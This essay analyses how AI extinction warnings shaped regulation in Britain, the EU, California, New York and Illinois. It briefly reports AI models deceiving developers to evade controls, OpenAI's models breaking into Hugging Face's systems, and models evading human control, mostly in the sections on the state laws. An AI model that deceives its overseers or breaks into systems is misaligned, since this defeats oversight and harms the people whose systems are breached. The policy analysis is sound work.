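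By the fall, Kanishka Narayan had joined the cabinet as AI minister and argued that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence. He said the country lacked the necessary energy and data centers, and that its copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model. He would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill." *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) quotes a lawyer, John Buyers, who thinks Narayan overstated the law. A developer who trains a model on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the copyright owners, but can avoid this by buying licenses. Neither obstacle Narayan mentioned would protect Britain from a superintelligence built abroad.

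Burnham sounded much more alarmed on November 30. He warned that AI was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" at which it could improve itself without human direction, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He said this view came from conversations with AI company heads and the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that the institute had told him current safety methods have "significant limitations" and have not been reliably proven to work on more powerful systems.

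The institute is unusually well placed to deliver the warning because its staff have technical expertise and access to advanced models but no AI product to sell. ControlAI had briefed the prime minister's office before Burnham took over, so its campaign may have made him more likely to speak, but nothing he said shows that it did. He also had a more immediate reason, because the work and pensions ministry had just suffered a cyberattack that he suspected AI had enabled.

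Burnham promised a cabinet committee on AI and an international "Manchester Compact" under which people would keep control of AI systems. He asked companies to be open about risks and offered them independent testing. He did not announce a ban, a kill switch or a law making the testing compulsory.

Some MPs want more. Twelve days earlier, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) had found that Britain's AI safeguards lacked, among other things, mandatory incident reporting and a "power to stop". Chris Bloore, one of the committee's 11 members, had co-sponsored NC12. The committee argued mainly that Britain won't get the full economic benefit of AI unless people trust it, which is an easier case to make to a government that wants growth.

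### Access to ministers, and the first results abroad

ControlAI mostly briefed politicians outside the government, while AI companies met the ministers who decide what the government will support. Using official disclosures for the last quarter of 2024 and all of 2025, lgonza and a co-writer counted at least 530 AI-related meetings between ministers and the industry or its supporters, and about one with ControlAI. At the technology department, industry voices outnumbered others by almost nine to one. Google and its DeepMind laboratory alone had 37 meetings there, while everyone outside the industry had 28.

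These numbers show who had access to ministers, but not whether anyone changed a minister's mind. Many of the meetings were probably about investment, public services or skills, and some companies want binding rules. But a minister who hears mostly from the industry will learn more about what a regulation would cost than about why someone might want it. MPs told García Martínez that technology companies often lobbied them about AI's benefits and that it was refreshing to hear about the risks.

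ControlAI has since tried the same approach in other countries. In Canada, one employee met 100 lawmakers in about nine months. Andrea (2026), who testified in Canada for ControlAI, credits the campaign with a series of parliamentary hearings on AI risk and superintelligence. Two witnesses were from ControlAI and several others from allied groups, so the hearings are stronger evidence that the campaign got its concerns onto the agenda than that Canadian legislators agreed with them.

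In the United States, the campaign had the equivalent of about one full-time employee and met 18 members of Congress and staff from more than 90 congressional offices over a similar period. British parliamentarians had usually attended in person, but in Washington the campaign mostly met aides, who would then have to repeat the warning to their bosses. A simple explanation therefore matters more, and a list of famous signatories is less vivid. The evaluation gives no conversion rate for either country.

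### Frank wording and concrete harms

In tests on the public, extinction was the least effective theme for getting people to act, which suggests that advocates should lead with jobs, children or environmental harms. ControlAI put extinction in its first sentence and still got 125 politicians to sign. The two results are compatible because the audiences had different amounts of time and were deciding different things.

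Someone who sees a message online may give it a few seconds and has little idea what to do about superintelligence. ControlAI's advisers had 45 minutes to explain the danger, answer objections and suggest something specific the politician could do. After one parliamentarian interrupted her to say, "I can go home very aware and still not know what to do," García Martínez began bringing up practical next steps much earlier.

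The campaign disproved the prediction that nobody would sign, but it did not show that frank wording works best. ControlAI did not offer a milder statement to a randomly chosen group of politicians for comparison, and such a statement might have attracted twice as many signatures. However, politicians who would not sign a statement containing the word "extinction" would probably also avoid defending a ban on superintelligence, so their signatures would mainly help someone who wants a weaker measure.

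Leading with concrete harms can also get a government to act only on those harms. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) said he took the recent warnings from AI companies and their employees "extremely seriously". He then turned to the ban on using AI to make intimate images of people without their consent and to a social media ban for children under 16. Both bans respond to real harms, but neither makes it harder to build superintelligence.

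Sobel uses both approaches. Six days after he introduced his ban, a parliamentary committee he chairs called for a broad AI law and a single regulator. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) quotes him on people's right to know when AI is used in decisions about them and to get redress when it goes wrong. He can make both arguments openly because he believes both. García Martínez warns that an advocate who changes the message to please each audience will be found out and lose their trust. If an adviser talks to one MP only about children and chatbots, and to another about extinction, the two MPs are likely to tell each other what they heard.

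## Whether warnings have produced regulation

Britain and the United States have no national law that limits advanced AI, but the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most powerful models. All four laws came after the public warnings of 2023, but the warnings did not necessarily cause them. A causal link is more plausible if the people who gave a warning also worked on the law, if the final text deals with catastrophe or loss of control, and if nothing else explains the law equally well.

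### The measures of 2023

In May 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Two weeks later he announced that Britain would host the first global summit on AI safety. In a speech just before the summit opened, he quoted the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence warning about extinction and said that Britain would not rush to regulate.

At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They agreed to cooperate on research but accepted no legal duties. The warnings almost certainly helped bring about the summit, since its host, Rishi Sunak, quoted one when explaining why he was holding it, but they did not persuade him that he needed a law. At the Paris summit in February 2025, JD Vance told delegates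 that he had come to discuss "AI opportunity" instead of AI safety, as Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff note in *How New Issues Become Polarized*.

President Joe Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023, required companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. Its definition of a dangerous model included one that could evade human control through deception. Bruce Reed, an aide who worked on the order, told the Associated Press that Biden had also grown more worried about AI after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI. But much of the order dealt with discrimination, privacy and jobs, which the White House had been working on since before ChatGPT, so the warnings explain the reporting rule better than they explain the order as a whole.

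Biden could issue the order without a vote in Congress, and Donald Trump could revoke it the same way. Trump did so on his first day back in office, when the rule was less than 15 months old. Its threshold of 10^26 operations outlasted it, because legislators in California and New York later used the same figure to decide which models their own bills would cover.

### Europe's systemic-risk rules

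The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, two years before the extinction statement, mainly to regulate uses of AI such as hiring and policing. Lawmakers later added rules for powerful general-purpose models, probably mainly because of ChatGPT's success. The European Parliament voted for such rules in June 2023, three months before Ursula von der Leyen quoted the extinction statement in a speech, so her speech can't have put the rules on the agenda.

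The final act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it, a tenth of Biden's threshold. According to *SB 53* (2025), a bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, regulators can also consider other evidence, such as how many businesses use the model, and a scientific panel can alert them to a dangerous model below the threshold. Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code, which lists loss of control among the risks they have to assess. Yoshua Bengio, who signed the extinction statement, helped lead its drafting.

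Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of their worldwide revenue and order them to withdraw a model. These powers are much stronger than any that American states have adopted, even though extinction warnings influenced the act as a whole less than they influenced the state laws.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the act's rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, by up to 16 months. It did not propose changing the start dates for the systemic-risk duties. Critics who say that extinction talk distracts governments from present harms could reasonably cite this difference as evidence. But European companies had complained that the technical standards for high-risk uses were not ready, which would explain the delay even if the warnings had no influence on it.

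### California's two attempts

Senate Bill 1047 has the clearest connection to a warning. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it in February 2024. Its sponsors included the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had published the extinction statement nine months earlier. Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio supported the bill. OpenAI, whose chief executive had signed the statement, opposed the bill and argued that AI safety was a matter for the federal government.

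The bill would have required developers of the largest models to have a safety plan and the ability to shut the whole system down before they started training. It would also have required them to hire outside auditors and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The state attorney general could have sued them over harm or an imminent threat to public safety, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

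Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, but he did not dismiss the danger. "We cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe," Newsom (2024) wrote in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, and disagreed with "those who say there's no problem here to solve". He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a "false sense of security" because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do. Nathan Calvin, then a lawyer for the Center for AI Safety's political arm, called the veto an "unnecessary and dangerous gamble" in a statement published by the California State Senate.

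Newsom then asked a group of academics and policy experts to recommend a better approach. Their final report, in June 2025, emphasized transparency and incident reporting. Wiener rewrote another bill, SB 53, to follow the report, and MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggests that the report may have given him the go-ahead. Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after his veto.

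SB 53 also applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties fall on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 ignored smaller models therefore applies to the law he signed too. The legislature acknowledges in its findings that smaller companies' models may become dangerous and require another law. The size threshold probably didn't decide the veto. SB 53 differs much more in what it requires of companies, since it dropped the shutdown requirement, the outside audits and the ban on releasing dangerous models.

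Legislators kept weakening SB 53 until the end. They removed a plan for independent audits from 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and took away the attorney general's power to update which developers the law covers. The committee described the resulting bill as a "very light-touch approach". Anthropic supported the bill, but the Silicon Valley Leadership Group still opposed it.

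The state senate passed SB 53 by 37 votes to 0 in May 2025, according to the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025). After Wiener added the safety rules, mild as they were, the final vote in September was 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

### New York and Illinois

New York followed a similar path. Andrew Gounardes, a Democratic state senator, and Alex Bores sponsored the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. In the press release *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, Gounardes (2025) warned of "catastrophic risks to humanity" and cited the International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by Bengio, on the danger of society losing control of AI. He also asked whether parents would let a child ride in a car without a seat belt.

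New York's RAISE Act passed the state senate almost unanimously in June 2025. It would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to Willkie's *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing almost all of it. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), legislators resisted and won back some provisions but agreed to adopt most of California's language the following year. Hochul's stated reason for the changes, quoted from her memo in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), was that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". She signed the rewritten version on March 27, 2026.

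The final act is still tougher than California's in a few ways. Companies must report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and a new office in the state's financial regulator can write further rules. Large developers must also register with that office and help pay for it.

Illinois then restored one of the duties that California had dropped. SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Legislators estimated that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026), so a company would find it hard to avoid all of them.

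| Bill | Would it bar the release of a dangerous model? | Independent audits | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | Yes | Yes | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% |
| California SB 53 | No | No | $1 million |
| New York RAISE Act, as first passed | Yes | No | $10 million, then $30 million |
| New York RAISE Act, final version | No | No | $1 million, then $3 million |
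| Illinois SB 315 | No | Yes, from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million |

### Do the duties match the danger?

None of the three state laws mentions extinction. California and New York define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or "evading the control" of its developer or user. Both laws therefore cover a sudden AI takeover that killed everyone, but they give developers the same duties for that risk as for a disaster that killed 51 people.

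Many national security practitioners fear that people could gradually give up control to AI over many years, without any incident large enough to count. The words "single incident" leave out this danger.

The reporting rules are also narrow. A company has to report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, because California's legislators removed some harmless incidents from the requirement. Companies must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, but only outside tests designed to provoke this behavior and only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's models hurt nobody when they broke into Hugging Face's systems, but the attack is the kind of early warning that a regulator most needs. OpenAI might have had to report it under the deception rule, though lawyers could argue at length about whether the rule applied.

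Under these laws, a developer can release any model it likes if it publishes a safety plan and follows it. The plan must explain how the company decides whether a model is too dangerous, but the state doesn't set the standard. Since New York can penalize a developer for breaking its own plan, companies have a reason to promise little. Gounardes's comparison with seat belts suited his original bill better than the final act, which lets developers set their own safety standards.

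Legislators in both states acknowledge in the laws' findings that the major developers already published such plans voluntarily. But the laws now forbid a company to quietly abandon its plan when a competitor gets ahead, or to knowingly mislead the public about catastrophic risk. The penalties are small, though. The smallest companies that face the full duties have $500 million in annual revenue, and a $1 million penalty is 0.2% of that. The European Union could fine a company with $10 billion in revenue up to $300 million.

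The most useful provision for extinction risk may be a little-noticed requirement in California and New York. Large developers must normally send the state a confidential summary every three months of any catastrophic risk they have assessed from using their own models internally. This covers unreleased systems, including those that help build the next generation, which worried the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier*. But a state official who read an alarming summary could not use these laws to stop the work. In 2026, a columnist in The Progressive made the same complaint about California's incident reports and wanted governments to have the legal power to shut down a dangerous system as soon as a crisis begins.

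### Kingdon's theory and the gap between states and Congress

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon offered a well-known explanation of why some problems lead to laws and others don't. He described three processes that mostly run separately. People come to see some condition as a problem that government should solve. Specialists develop proposals, often years before anyone in power wants them. The politics change through elections, shifts in the public mood or pressure from interest groups.

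Kingdon argued that a major policy change becomes likely when a recognized problem, a workable proposal and favorable politics come together. He called this a policy window. It may close quickly, so someone has to be ready to offer the proposal as a solution to the problem while it is open. In this theory, a warning mainly affects whether the problem is recognized. Even if it convinces everyone that AI is dangerous, it can fail to produce regulation if there is no agreed bill or the politics are unfavorable.

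Officials in Washington and the state capitals had heard the same warnings, so the warnings can't explain why only the states acted. The states had a better proposal. After the veto, California had a plan based on advice its governor had requested, and New York's governor and legislature could settle their dispute by borrowing that plan. Illinois could start with a text that two other states had accepted and that the companies already had to follow. In September 2026, members of Congress were still choosing among a kill switch, a testing program, a safety board and a ban.

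This copying was new. Chinnu Parinandi, a political scientist, studied 181 state AI bills from 2018 to 2022 and said in the Niskanen Center's *Making AI policy* (2025) that he found no clear sign that states were following each other. Asked in August 2025 whether states were treating AI as a massive risk, he said they saw it as a "fairly normal policy problem", partly because large companies viewed AI as a chance to make money.

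Politics also made it easier to pass laws in the states than in Congress. Democrats held the governorship and both legislative chambers in all three states, while Republicans controlled Congress and the president opposed new limits. A Senate minority can also block most federal bills, which need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. Parinandi found that states under unified Democratic control were more likely to adopt AI laws. But party control can't be the whole explanation, because most of the roughly 15 states under Democratic control in 2025 have passed nothing similar. The Illinois House also approved SB 315 unanimously, so Republicans voted for it too (Varona, 2026, *Illinois Nears Frontier AI Safety Law With Audit Mandate*).

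Persistent sponsors probably account for some of the remaining difference. Newsom vetoed Wiener's first bill in 2024, but Wiener had another ready when the governor's experts reported. Newsom's veto message also made the second bill easier to write, because it showed which arguments he accepted.

Kingdon's theory is easier to apply after a law passes than before, because in hindsight anyone can find a problem, a proposal and some favorable politics. It would be more convincing if it also predicted what happens next. It implies that another frightening resignation in 2027 would do less to get a law passed than an agreement among the sponsors of the rival federal bills, and the new Congress will give some indication of whether that is right.

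### How AI becomes partisan

Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff looked at why state legislators of both parties often agreed about AI in its early years. They invited 7,355 legislators to take a survey in December 2021, and 129 offices (less than 2%) replied. They also studied four debates over AI laws that states passed between 2019 and 2022.

In the survey, 65% of legislators wanted to start regulating AI right away, with no significant difference between the parties. Seventy-three percent agreed that AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern. The parties differed more over what government should do, with 67% of Democrats but 38% of Republicans favoring formal regulation. Most Republicans preferred looser oversight.

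The debates followed the same pattern. In Idaho in 2019, a Republican legislator proposed requiring proof that software for deciding who gets bail was free of racial bias. Opponents denied that such bias existed. After he replaced the requirement with one that only let the public inspect the software, the bill passed unanimously. Bail companies, which would lose business if courts used the software, had helped write the bill.

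- Illinois legislators from both parties agreed in 2019 that employers should tell applicants when AI reviews their video interviews. Some Republicans objected two years later, when an amendment made certain employers report the race of applicants.
- In Colorado, a 2021 law on discrimination by insurance software passed on a party-line vote after a fight between insurers and civil rights groups.
- A 2022 Colorado law that restricted facial recognition in schools and policing won some Republican votes. Six academics had spoken or submitted testimony for it, and only two industry witnesses opposed it.

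Jacobson and colleagues conclude that legislators cooperate when a problem seems new, the proposed rule is mild and credible experts support it. Legislators tend to divide when a bill involves an issue already associated with one party, such as racial justice, or gives government more power. The researchers suspect that some of the early agreement was a "pseudo-consensus", in which Democrats accepted a weak law as a first step while Republicans accepted it to avoid a stronger one.

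None of these debates concerned extinction, and all took place before most people had heard of ChatGPT. The study also left out failed bills, where party conflict might have done the most damage. Still, its conclusions fit the later safety laws well. Neither party had an established position on rogue AI, so a warning about it could attract legislators from both, and the duty to publish a safety plan is mild. If those conclusions are right, supporters of a shutdown power or a licensing system should expect more partisan opposition than Wiener met in 2025, even from legislators who accept the same warnings.

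### Public concern and political money

Most voters already share the concern. In an October 2026 AP-NORC poll, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast, including majorities of both parties, and only 8% said too slowly. A September Quinnipiac University poll found that 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, though that question didn't measure how likely they thought this was. Both polls came after the three state laws, so their results can't explain why those laws were passed.

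The public also seems to want safety more than speed. In the seven-country experiment in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, people were 12 percentage points more likely to choose rules that put safety ahead of innovation. Americans clearly preferred safety too, and left- and right-wing respondents showed no sign of wanting different designs. But people with high incomes, university degrees and professional jobs favored safety less strongly. Officials mostly come from this group, which might make them underestimate how much other voters want caution.

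A senator can ignore a worry that 73% of voters share if almost none of them would change their vote over it, but a company will closely follow a law that it expects to reduce its profits. Leading the Future, a political action committee, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from Marc Andreessen's investment firm, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others. It wanted a single national policy with fewer limits on AI companies. In November it chose Bores as its first target because he had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress.

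Hochul was then deciding whether to sign that bill. The campaign gave ambitious New York politicians a reason to be careful, but nothing shows that it changed her decision, and she had her own objections to the text. The other side now has corporate money too. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who favor AI safeguards. With companies funding both sides, political spending may do less to stop regulation altogether, but it is still likely to affect which measures Congress considers practical.

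### The federal effort to override state laws

The state laws could still be blocked. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed the measure in July by 99 votes to 1. In December Trump tried to do something similar without Congress by ordering federal agencies to challenge state laws that conflicted with a "minimally burdensome national standard". According to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, the administration planned to use lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding.

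Hochul signed the first version of the RAISE Act eight days later (Levi, Cruz Melendez and colleagues, *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law*, 2026). "The federal government doesn't care about protecting you from the harms of AI," she wrote. Trump's opposition may therefore have made the law more attractive to Hochul, a Democrat, because signing it let her defy him. Newsom had also cited the lack of federal action when he wrote that California might need its own rules.

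An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration needs help from a court or Congress. In March 2026 it published a policy framework in which it asked Congress to override state laws on AI development. Several federal safety bills would also replace some state rules. Replacing state laws could make the country safer if the federal law were stronger, since a national regulator could reach companies that no single state can control. But Congress could also pass a weaker law, and the warnings would then have produced less regulation than the states had already adopted.

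California and New York have prepared for a federal standard. Under their laws, companies can meet the incident-reporting duties by following federal rules that the state finds at least as strict.

### How much the warnings caused

The warnings are a considerable part of why the state safety laws exist. A legislature concerned only with bias, jobs or deepfakes would have had little reason to regulate models based on the computing power used to train them, or to mention models that evade their developers' control. People who feared catastrophe wrote those ideas into SB 1047, and the later bills kept them. The committee that analyzed SB 53 also quoted the extinction statement to legislators, but only once in a long document, which gave at least as much space to biological weapons, cyberattacks and experiments in which models deceived people.

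The alarm of 2026 came too late to influence these laws. Pritzker signed the last of them two weeks before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack and two months before Jacob Coxon resigned. The states acted when extinction was much less prominent in the news, which suggests that years of drafting and bargaining did more to get the laws passed than a burst of public fear would have. Europe would probably have regulated powerful models in any case, because its lawmakers had already concluded from ChatGPT that the original AI Act left a gap.

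The warnings had much less effect on how strong the duties were. Newsom accepted in 2024 that a catastrophe was possible, yet he vetoed the bill that might have kept a dangerous model off the market. By the time he signed SB 53, there was more evidence that models could deceive people, but the bill's duties were lighter. Legislators had weakened the duties mainly to satisfy companies and governors who often agreed that the risk was real. Advocates who want stronger laws may therefore gain little by persuading such officials that the danger is greater, unless they can also show that a particular duty would work and that companies could meet it.
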